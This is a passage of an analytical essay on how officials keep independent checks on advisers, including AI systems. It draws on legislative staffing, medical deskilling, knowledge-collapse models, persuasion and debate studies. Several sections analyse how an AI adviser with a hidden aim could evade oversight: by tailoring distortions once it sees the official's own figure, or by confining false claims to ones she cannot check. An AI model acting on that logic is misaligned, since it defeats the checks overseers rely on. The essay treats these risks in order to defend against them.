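A judge who can order a cheap check gets better evidence without ever ordering one. Roosevelt's aides may likewise have reported more carefully on matters he never asked anyone else about. Even a complete record could miss this effect, which is the most important one, because the official advice would already have improved and no document would show a private source changing a decision.

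Comparing leaders who had private channels with leaders who did not would not show whether the channels helped. A leader is more likely to look for his own sources if he already distrusts his officials, often with good reason. If his government then performs badly, the officials may be to blame rather than the channel. Yongzheng's audits come closer to a fair test because they compared the silver in the treasuries with accounts the Board had approved. They measured how much his officials had been hiding, but not how much better he governed once he knew.

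## How institutions and people lose their own sources

The Yongzheng emperor closed his audit office in 1725 because he thought it had done its job. Decision-makers often lose their independent sources through their own actions, when they stop paying for them or stop using them.

One reason institutions lose their own sources is that they pay for them every year but benefit only occasionally. Suppose a ministry's research office costs 20 million pounds a year, and about one year in 15 it prevents a mistake that would have cost 500 million. The office is worth keeping, because it saves an average of 33 million a year. But a minister who serves for four years has a 76 percent chance of leaving before it prevents such a mistake, and she could have spent the 80 million it cost in that time on something voters would notice.

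That calculation leaves out deterrence, which is even harder to see. The judge never used her power to order a cheap check, but having that power prevented most wrongful convictions.

A source that the decision-maker uses can also look unnecessary. If the minister's own surveys agree with the agency's figures for ten years, she may decide that the agency is honest and cancel the surveys. But an agency that was honest only because of the surveys would have left the same record. She could tell the difference by announcing the end of the surveys and secretly continuing them, but few governments could keep that secret for long.

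### Congress closes its technology office

In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as its own source of technical advice. The office had 190 employees and produced about 50 publications a year, according to the American Institute of Physics in *On the Edge* (1995). Six representatives and six senators oversaw it, with equal numbers from each party.

The Republicans who won control of Congress in 1994 had promised to cut its staff. The Office of Technology Assessment cost 22 million dollars a year, less than 1 percent of the 2.4 billion that Congress spent on the legislative branch. Senate leaders wanted to save 200 million, AIP (1995) reported, and closing the office would save about a ninth of that. The House voted to move the office's work to the Congressional Research Service with a budget of 15 million. In the Senate, an attempt to save the office failed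 by 54 votes to 45. Negotiators from the two houses then agreed to close it, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). Congress stopped funding the office but, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out, never repealed the law that created it.

When the Office of Technology Assessment closed, the Los Angeles Times asked in *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) whether it had been vital or had mostly duplicated work available elsewhere. That is still hard to answer, because Congress kept two much larger research agencies and nobody can test how Congress would have voted with the office in place. Congress clearly lost expertise, but the closure alone doesn't show that lobbyists gained influence.

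The closure of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) shows that a government can close an office much faster than it can replace one. Congress had its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), take over some of the work, but Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts only 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019. The OTA had produced 50 publications a year, though not all were full assessments. In 2019 the GAO set up a new science and technology office with 49 analysts and planned to increase that to 140, still fewer people than the OTA had in 1995. The GAO's expansion also made Congress less likely to revive the OTA. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Academy of Public Administration didn't evaluate that option in a 2019 study because the GAO was already building its own capacity.

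Some governments are building this kind of capacity to check AI developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs its own researchers to test new models, sometimes before their release. Its staff and budget don't depend on the developers. But it usually needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, so developers keep some control over what it can find out.

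### Legislatures that borrow their bills

American state legislatures provide a better test of what happens when decision-makers lack their own sources, because there are fifty and their resources differ greatly. Some meet all year and employ many staff, while others meet for a few months every two years.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, or ALEC, offers help to lawmakers who have little of their own. Its members are companies, conservative groups and about 2,000 state lawmakers, mostly Republicans. Together they draft "model bills" for lawmakers to introduce in their own states. Companies pay $7,000 to $25,000 a year. Lawmakers pay $50 and get the finished bills, research and expert witnesses. In the early 1990s, ALEC said it answered 100 to 200 research requests a month. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he would take ALEC's ideas home,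 "disguise them a little bit" and call them his own.

Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, combined leaked ALEC records with a survey of state legislators, both from 1995. States were more likely to enact ALEC's bills if their lawmakers had fewer resources and spent less of their time on legislation. Within legislatures, junior members without leadership posts were more likely to sponsor the bills. This is evidence that such lawmakers were more exposed to a biased adviser, since companies wrote many of the bills and could block those they disliked.

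In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin used software to match nearly 1,000 leaked proposals with state bills from 1995 to 2013. They estimate that lawmakers derived 10,370 bills from the proposals and enacted 1,573 of those bills, or about 83 a year across the country.

Some of those laws would probably have passed anyway. ALEC's bills also did better where lawmakers were conservative or saw business as their constituency, and a conservative with a large staff might still use ALEC's text because he agrees with it. Hertel-Fernandez argues that agreement and a lack of resources both play a part, and that a lack of resources matters most for lawmakers who already lean towards business. But states with small legislatures differ from the others in many ways, and data from a single year can't separate the effects of all those differences. A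 better test would follow the same states as they cut or expanded their staff.

Term limits should have a similar effect, because they replace experienced lawmakers with new ones. The finding about junior members is only indirect evidence for this. The first state term limits didn't force anyone out until 1996, a year after these data, and a new member in an experienced legislature can still ask colleagues for help.

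Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, studied copying more broadly. They collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between states from 1982 to 2014, and compared each law with those of states that had acted earlier. Their measure, which people also use to detect plagiarism, treats each text as a list of word counts, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

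The similarity score equals 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Only states that passed a law have a text to compare, so the researchers first modelled which states would act and then how much those states would copy. Legislatures with fewer resources copied more. A shortage of money for staff seemed the most likely cause, but Hansen and colleagues call the evidence for this inconclusive.

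The poorly staffed legislatures copied from other states, so this finding shows that they do less of their own drafting, not that they listen more to lobbyists. Some of those states had started from an interest group's model, however, so a legislature that copied them could also be adopting the group's text. An article on the London School of Economics' blog, LSE (2015), reports that on two issues, lawmakers tended to work from interest groups' models rather than from other states' laws.

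Copying can also cause problems when nobody intends to mislead. The governor of Missouri once vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal law, an error that lawmakers had copied from an ALEC model. In *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022), Jansa told Route Fifty that copying was associated with about 12 percent less success in registering organ donors, although most of the benefit came from having the policy at all.

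Lawmakers may also be choosing sensibly where to save effort. Hansen and Jansa (2021), in *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, extended the study to 18 policies and found that legislatures with few resources rewrote complex bills about as much as well-funded ones did. They rewrote simpler bills less, but an outsider's text is less likely to hide something important in those. The inattentive decision-makers in the earlier models can likewise save their attention for the choices that matter.

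### Doctors who have used AI

A legislature loses its own sources when it cuts staff, but a person can lose hers without anyone deciding it, through lack of practice. Some of the best evidence of this loss through lack of practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancer. Software can now mark suspected growths on the screen.

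Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without such software, before and after their four Polish centres introduced it. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way. It cautions that the patients, the season or some other trend could explain the fall, because the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use the software.

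A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
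|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their results afterwards were no better or worse than at the start, once adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software and may never have relied on it. The Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss either, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one, and three of the less experienced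 doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

Other studies also give evidence against a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with the software did better in later examinations than those trained without it, though the study included only six doctors.

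Even if the Polish result is right, it shows only a loss of skill, because the software has no stake in what the doctor finds. But the loss would be hard to notice while the software is running. Suppose the software misses 10 percent of growths, and a doctor who looks for herself misses 20 percent, independently of the software. Together they miss 2 percent. If her detection rate falls by a fifth, from 80 to 64 percent, they miss 3.6 percent. The number of missed growths would nearly double, but the hospital might not notice because it would still find more than 96 percent of them.

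Evidence from other kinds of work is weaker. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people wrote essays with a language model. Most couldn't quote from their own essays afterwards, and when they later wrote without help, they did worse than people who had never used the model. Kallel and El Louadi give the experiment little weight because it was small and short, and because neuroscientists disagree about what its brain measurements mean.

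### A model of knowledge collapse

If one doctor stops practising, she can still learn from colleagues. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens if everyone relies on AI at once in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*.

In a flood version of their model, an official in every town has to decide how to protect it. She needs general knowledge of how floods behave and local knowledge of her river. Studying the river gives her the local knowledge and adds slightly to what all officials know about floods. She gets almost none of the benefit from that addition herself, so she ignores it when she decides how much to study. An AI system then offers her good advice about her river, and she studies the river less. The other officials do the same, and their shared knowledge goes out of date as the climate changes.

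The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. For local knowledge,

local precision = starting precision + effort + accuracy of the AI advice

Shared knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1/(next shared precision) = 1/(current shared precision + total effort) + change in the world

Each official succeeds only if she gets both the general and the local part right, to within a fixed margin. General knowledge therefore makes her own effort more worthwhile, while AI advice makes it less so. The table shows where the model settles for one set of simple values. Local precision starts at 1, and each unit of effort per official adds 1 to local precision and 100 to shared precision. Changes in the world add 0.1 to the variance, and effort reduces an official's payoff by half the square of that effort.

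| Accuracy of AI advice | Effort (no AI = 100) | General part right | Local part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99% | 73% | 72% |
| 4 | 7 | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| 9 | 0.3 | 59% | 99.8% | 59% |
| 12 | 0.03 | 38% | 99.97% | 38% |

Moderately accurate advice helps, but very accurate advice eventually does more harm than good. When advice with an accuracy of 9 first arrives, officials still have the knowledge that earlier officials built up, and their success rate jumps from 72 to 99 percent. It then falls to 59 percent as that knowledge goes out of date. No official makes a mistake by relying on the advice, because studying harder on her own would hardly change what everyone knows.

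In this example, a 1 percent fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by 1 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if the same fall reduces effort by more than 4 percent, shared knowledge can collapse completely. In that case, when shared knowledge is below a certain level, people have too little reason to learn, so they learn less and shared knowledge falls to zero. More accurate AI advice raises that level, and if the advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge collapses wherever it starts.

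The results depend heavily on the assumption that local knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. The basic model also assumes that the AI system supplies no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the same forces operate if the system can generate some, but not enough to fully replace human learning, although some general knowledge then survives a collapse.

Some evidence supports the first step. In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may have moved their discussions somewhere less visible. They also say the model leaves out the possibility that people use the time AI saves them to work on harder problems whose solutions add to public knowledge. Their main objection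 is that the prediction of collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when AI advice improves, which nobody has measured.

In another reply, *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. Real professions have older members who learned without AI and can teach what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the results about collapse. In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Thiemo Fetzer accepts the mechanism and blames markets that pay for private predictions but not for checking and sharing knowledge.

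The AI system in the model is unbiased, so officials lose knowledge without anyone misleading them. If the system's developer later gained an interest in larger barriers, officials who had stopped studying floods would find that harder to notice.

One remedy that follows from the model is to limit the AI system. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a temporary moratorium while shared knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. This would deny people good advice now to protect knowledge later, and a government would have to know at what level of accuracy the danger begins. The other remedy is to help people share what they learn, which always improves welfare in the model. Acemoglu and colleagues also note that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, keep effort from falling too far. A hospital could also have its doctors do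 some examinations without AI, which would show whether they are still able to.

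## Advice from an AI system that knows far more

An official who keeps up her own knowledge may still know far less than the AI system that advises her. Suppose the minister can use her notebooks to estimate the right budget for the flood barrier with a typical error of 20 million pounds, while an AI system's estimate has a typical error of 2 million. Precision depends on the squared error, so the system is 100 times as precise. If the two sources err independently, each deserves weight in proportion to its precision:

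weight on her own estimate = 1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1 percent

Giving the notebooks that weight lowers her typical error only from 2 million to 1.99 million, so they are of little use as an input to the decision.

### A poor estimate can still raise an alarm

That calculation assumes that the system's estimate is honest. If the minister isn't sure of that, she can use the notebooks as a check. Suppose she calls in an auditor whenever the system's figure is more than 40 million away from her own:

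| Distortion in the system's figure | Chance that she calls the auditor |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 10 million | 7% |
| 50 million | 69% |
| 80 million | 98% |

Notebooks that should get 1 percent of the weight would therefore expose most large distortions, but would also prompt a needless audit about one time in 20. They are almost useless for detecting a distortion of 10 million in a single decision. But if the system added 10 million every time, the average gap between its figures and hers would stand out after about 16 decisions.

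The alarm works only if the system has no access to her figure. An adviser who could see it would never go more than 40 million beyond it, just as the prosecutor could tailor his investigation once he saw the clerk's opinion. An AI system that searches a ministry's files and drafts its letters has access to much of what the minister might use to check it, including the lock-keeper's notebooks if they have been scanned.

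### Spot checks

Advice usually contains many claims, and an official can check a few of them. If a briefing contains 20 false claims, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a check that would expose it, the chance that she catches at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

This discourages an adviser from lying often, but does much less to discourage a single important lie, which would succeed 95 percent of the time. To deter that lie, the adviser's loss from getting caught would have to be more than 19 times the gain from succeeding.

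Checks can also fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the human as the verifier of an AI system's claims, and its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. If the official's checks miss three in ten false claims she examines, her chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls to 51 percent.

If the adviser knows which claims an official can check, her chance of catching a false one could fall to zero, because the adviser can limit false claims to those she can't check. Officials tend to check what they already understand, so their checks are easy to predict. An official could instead check claims chosen at random from the whole briefing, but she would then need specialists who could examine any claim selected.

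*Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives an example in which an adviser's knowledge of what will later be discovered hurts both sides. A work of art is equally likely to be an original, a good fake or an obvious fake. The buyer gains 1 from buying an original and loses 5 from buying any fake. The seller gains 1 from selling an original or a good fake, but loses 5 from selling an obvious fake because the sale will eventually ruin her reputation.

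If the seller can tell all three apart, she recommends good fakes as well as originals. The buyer would then lose 2 on average by buying, so he never buys. If she knows only whether the work is a fake, she expects to lose 2 by selling a fake, so she honestly recommends only originals. She and the buyer then each gain 1/3 on average. A more capable AI system might likewise be less trustworthy if it could tell which errors someone would eventually discover.

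### When a better-informed adviser helps

The art seller's aims depend on what she is selling. By contrast, Whitmeyer (2023), in *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver When the Sender Has Transparent Motives*, considers an expert who ranks the decision-maker's actions the same way whatever the truth is. The decision-maker knows this ranking. If such an expert becomes better informed, the decision-maker's best and worst equilibria are both at least as good for her as before.

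An expert with fixed aims must get the same payoff from every message he uses, because otherwise he would send only the one with the highest payoff. He is therefore willing to choose among them as if he knew less. For instance, an expert who knows the truth can imitate one whose survey is right 80 percent of the time by acting as if the opposite were true in one case out of five. Any equilibrium with the less informed expert therefore remains possible when the expert knows more.

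However, the decision-maker doesn't necessarily gain. A prosecutor who always wants a conviction and can say anything conveys nothing, no matter how much he knows. The proof also relies on the decision-maker having no information of her own. If she has a private signal, a message can benefit the expert more when the facts support it, so he may no longer be willing to imitate someone who knows less.

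Whether an AI system has known, fixed aims depends on how well people can test it. A developer can finish training a model, leave it unchanged, and let outsiders ask it thousands of questions before a minister consults it. This resembles the commitment in Bayesian persuasion.

The resemblance is incomplete. The judge knew the prosecutor's whole rule, while tests show only how a model answers questions like those the testers asked. A developer may also update the model or give it new instructions after testing. And commitment doesn't guarantee good advice, since the judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's investigation when she had no other source of information.

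If a model has an aim that testing didn't reveal, its advice is closer to cheap talk from an expert of unknown bias. Uncertainty about an adviser's bias can hurt a decision-maker even when the adviser has none. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) cites a result by Morgan and Stocken that communication stays inefficient if there is any chance that the expert's interests differ from the decision-maker's. An aligned AI system would therefore be less useful to an official who couldn't tell that it was aligned.

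### How true statements can mislead

Even if the minister could verify every claim in a briefing, the adviser could still choose which true claims to include. *The Power of Referential Advice* (Callander, Lambert and Matouschek, 2021) shows how an expert can use accurate information about other options to make his recommendation more persuasive.

For example, a minister wants to lower a river by exactly 100 centimetres, because boats need the remaining depth. She wants to minimise the average squared difference between the actual drop and this target. A contractor on a fixed fee wants to dredge as short a stretch as possible. Each kilometre of dredging lowers the river by 10 centimetres on average, but dredging further sometimes raises the level again. The contractor knows the result for every distance. The minister knows only the average and the variance, which grows by 200 for each kilometre.

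With no advice, she would dredge 9 kilometres and expect the river to fall by 90 centimetres. She stops short of 100 centimetres because each extra kilometre adds risk. If the contractor may only recommend a distance and prove its result, he can offer her the shortest distance that lowers the river by 90 centimetres. She accepts, because going further would again add more risk than it was worth. She now gets the 90 centimetres for certain, rather than only in expectation, and he still dredges 9 kilometres on average.

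Now suppose he can tell her more. Dredging the first 5 kilometres lowers the river by 80 centimetres. If that were all she knew, she would dredge another kilometre, which would reduce her typical error from 20 centimetres to about 17. But he also proves that just past the 5-kilometre mark, the total fall shrinks to 75 centimetres. If she dredges beyond there, her typical error will be at least 20 centimetres, so she may as well stop at 5 kilometres. He doesn't mention that dredging 7 kilometres would lower the river by exactly the 100 centimetres she wants.

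Everything the contractor told her was true, and she could have checked it all without learning about the seventh kilometre. Callander and colleagues find that advice of this kind can, more often than not, leave the decision-maker worse off than no advice would. She still has reason to listen, because the advice prevents rare disasters.

Writing for a general audience, Callander and colleagues suggest asking experts for a recommendation without the accompanying report. This remedy depends on being able to verify the recommendation. Aybas and Callander study a similar problem in which the expert can say anything, and find an equilibrium in which the expert gets exactly the outcome he would have chosen himself.

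The flood agency had less power because the minister could subtract 10 million from any figure it gave her. In a complex decision, knowing which plan the adviser likes best doesn't tell her what a slightly different plan would do, so she accepts the recommendation even though she knows whose interests it serves.

Independent information is therefore most useful when it concerns the options the adviser left out. A minister who can afford only one survey would learn more by testing the seventh kilometre, which the adviser left out, than by confirming the adviser's result for the fifth.

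### Trials of AI persuasion

These models assume that decision-makers draw the right conclusions from what they hear. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems could change ordinary people's minds. In their first three experiments, participants in Britain rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a person. The human persuaders included finalists and semi-finalists from major international debating competitions, who chose the topics, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

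| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI system | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13 to 14 |

In a fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a 1 pound bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers who had raised money for such causes professionally increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21 pence.

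The AI systems' lead seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages as short and slow as the coached debaters', they made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. If a listener has time to check one claim at random, the chance of checking any given claim is 8 percent when there are 12 claims and less than 3 percent when there are 37.

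Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

Prior knowledge slightly narrowed the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders. The systems beat human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the topic and by 5.4 points among people who knew more. These figures don't measure how far knowledge reduced the effect of AI persuasion itself.

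The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the average shift from talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading protects a minister less, because she may sign a contract the same afternoon. But she usually has staff, and more time than the 14 minutes a typical conversation lasted, so the trials may overstate how easily an AI system could persuade her.

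Telling people about an adviser's aims helps a little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 people in total, in which a general warning that AI can persuade offered some protection. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 28 percent. Neither warning identifies which claims are false, so people who heed it may also discount good advice.

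### Debates in front of less-informed judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, give a more direct measure of how well a right answer survives bad advice. They asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, then had them question a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time:

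| Person's first answer | Adviser argued for | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 18.9% |

People who started with the right answer kept it only about half the time when the adviser argued against it. Some had probably guessed, since each question had only two possible answers. Even so, their own judgement was a weak defence against GPT-4o, which newer systems have long since overtaken.

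The same people did better when two copies of the model argued opposite sides. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent after debates, but fell from 61 to 60 percent after sessions with the single adviser. An opponent can point out a false claim that the judge would not have thought to check.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and obscure scientific topics. Its five experiments on people had 507 participants. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent among people who read a debate, but did not change significantly among those with a single adviser. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. Individuals who had read a debate still did only slightly better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

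When weaker AI models replaced the human judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy seemed to fall from 85 to 79 percent.

Advisers are harder to check when they are much more capable than the people judging their advice. According to a review in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges with a single adviser agree with it more often when it is stronger, which makes them less accurate if it argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on supervising a stronger system, in which debate worked better than the other methods tested at a given gap in ability, but every method worked less often as the gap grew.

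These experiments put the single adviser at a disadvantage by making it wrong half the time, and few people would keep consulting such an adviser. If the adviser in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had been right 70 percent of the time, and people had responded to each argument as they did, they would have ended up as accurate as they were after debates. Debate is more useful as protection against an adviser that might be wrong or dishonest than as an improvement on one that is usually right.

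### Ministers who consult chatbots

In August 2025, Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, said he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a "second opinion". As Min (2025) reports in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT*, he asked them what others had done and whether his government should think "the complete opposite". Kristersson was using the chatbots as an independent source to test the advice of people around him.

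That is a sensible use of a second adviser if the first advisers aren't using it too. But Kristersson said his colleagues also used AI in their daily work. If an aide had used ChatGPT to prepare a proposal, the prime minister might get the same advice when he asked it for a second opinion.

Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on it for simple things could lead to overconfidence, according to PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'*. Kristersson's office replied that he used it as a sounding board and gave it no sensitive information. Another critic thought a good analyst could piece together the government's thinking from small clues. A leader's questions also show what he doesn't know, and an adviser would need that information to work out which claims he can't check.

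When Peter Kyle was Britain's technology secretary, he asked ChatGPT why British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026).

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest toward giving an AI system a formal advisory role in government. The Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* describes a plan to make a National Artificial Intelligence System an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. None of these reports shows that a chatbot changed a particular decision.

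### When the other sources come from AI too

A minister who doesn't use AI may still depend on it. The British government used an AI tool called Consult to analyse more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Tech.eu also reports that members of Parliament increasingly write their speeches with ChatGPT, and Narayan has urged them to stop. In Sweden, one member of parliament used it to write 180 questions to ministers. Rowe reports in *No 10 insists PM writes 'most of his own speeches'* that a photographer caught one of the British prime minister's aides asking ChatGPT about a draft speech, though its suggestions apparently weren't used.

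Consultations, speeches and parliamentary questions are some of the ways a minister hears from people outside her department. If AI systems write or filter them, they become less useful for checking what an AI system has told her. Suppose she is evenly split on whether to believe one of its claims, and a source that is right 80 percent of the time confirms it. If the source is independent, she should become 80 percent sure. If there is an even chance that it merely repeated the system's answer, she should be only 60 percent sure:

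0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

Here 0.9 is the chance of a confirmation if the claim is true, and 0.6 if it is false. If the source always repeats the system, she learns nothing from the confirmation. Contamination also weakens spot checks. If half the sources she checks against repeat the false claim, her chance of catching at least one of 20 falls from 64 to 40 percent.

The Emirates' plan puts the same system in the cabinet, on the Ministerial Development Council and on the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Suppose a government company's board approves a project, the council reviews it and the cabinet makes the final decision. If all three rely on the system, their approvals could all reflect its opinion rather than three independent ones. Using a different developer's model at each stage would help less than one might expect, because models tend to share errors.

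Keeping some original material is cheaper than building a separate source. If officials read 500 of the 50,000 consultation responses, chosen at random, they would have a 99 percent chance of seeing a given complaint that appeared in 1 percent of them. They could then check whether the AI tool's summary included it. This would work only if the responses reflected what people thought, and some people may have used a chatbot to write theirs.

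### When reliance is reasonable

An official who insists on her own judgement can do harm too. If the AI adviser in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had been right 99 percent of the time, and its arguments had swayed people as before, people would have ended up right only about 83 percent of the time. Nearly all their mistakes would have come from rejecting good advice. Tobias Wikström, who defended Kristersson in *Dagens industri*, thought the prime minister was right about the technology and understood that he couldn't simply trust its answers.

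Whether to rely on a system depends on how likely it is to be misaligned and how much damage it could do. Suppose the minister must choose between the AI system's estimate, with a typical error of 2 million pounds, and her own, with a typical error of 20 million. There is a probability p that the system has a hidden aim and shifts its figure by B million. With squared losses, she should follow the system if

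4 + pB² < 400

For a shift of 50 million, she should follow the system as long as the probability of a hidden aim is below about 16 percent. For a shift of 100 million, the limit is about 4 percent. If she could never reverse the decision, the possible loss might be so large that even a tiny probability would be too high.

A good record should make a minister more willing to rely on the system, but only for similar decisions. A system that gave honest answers about a thousand small repairs might have had nothing to gain by distorting them, and an agency can look honest only because it is surveyed. A minister who decides to follow the system can still write down her own figure before she reads its advice. This takes very little effort, and on the rare occasion when the two figures are 50 million apart, she has a reason to ask why.
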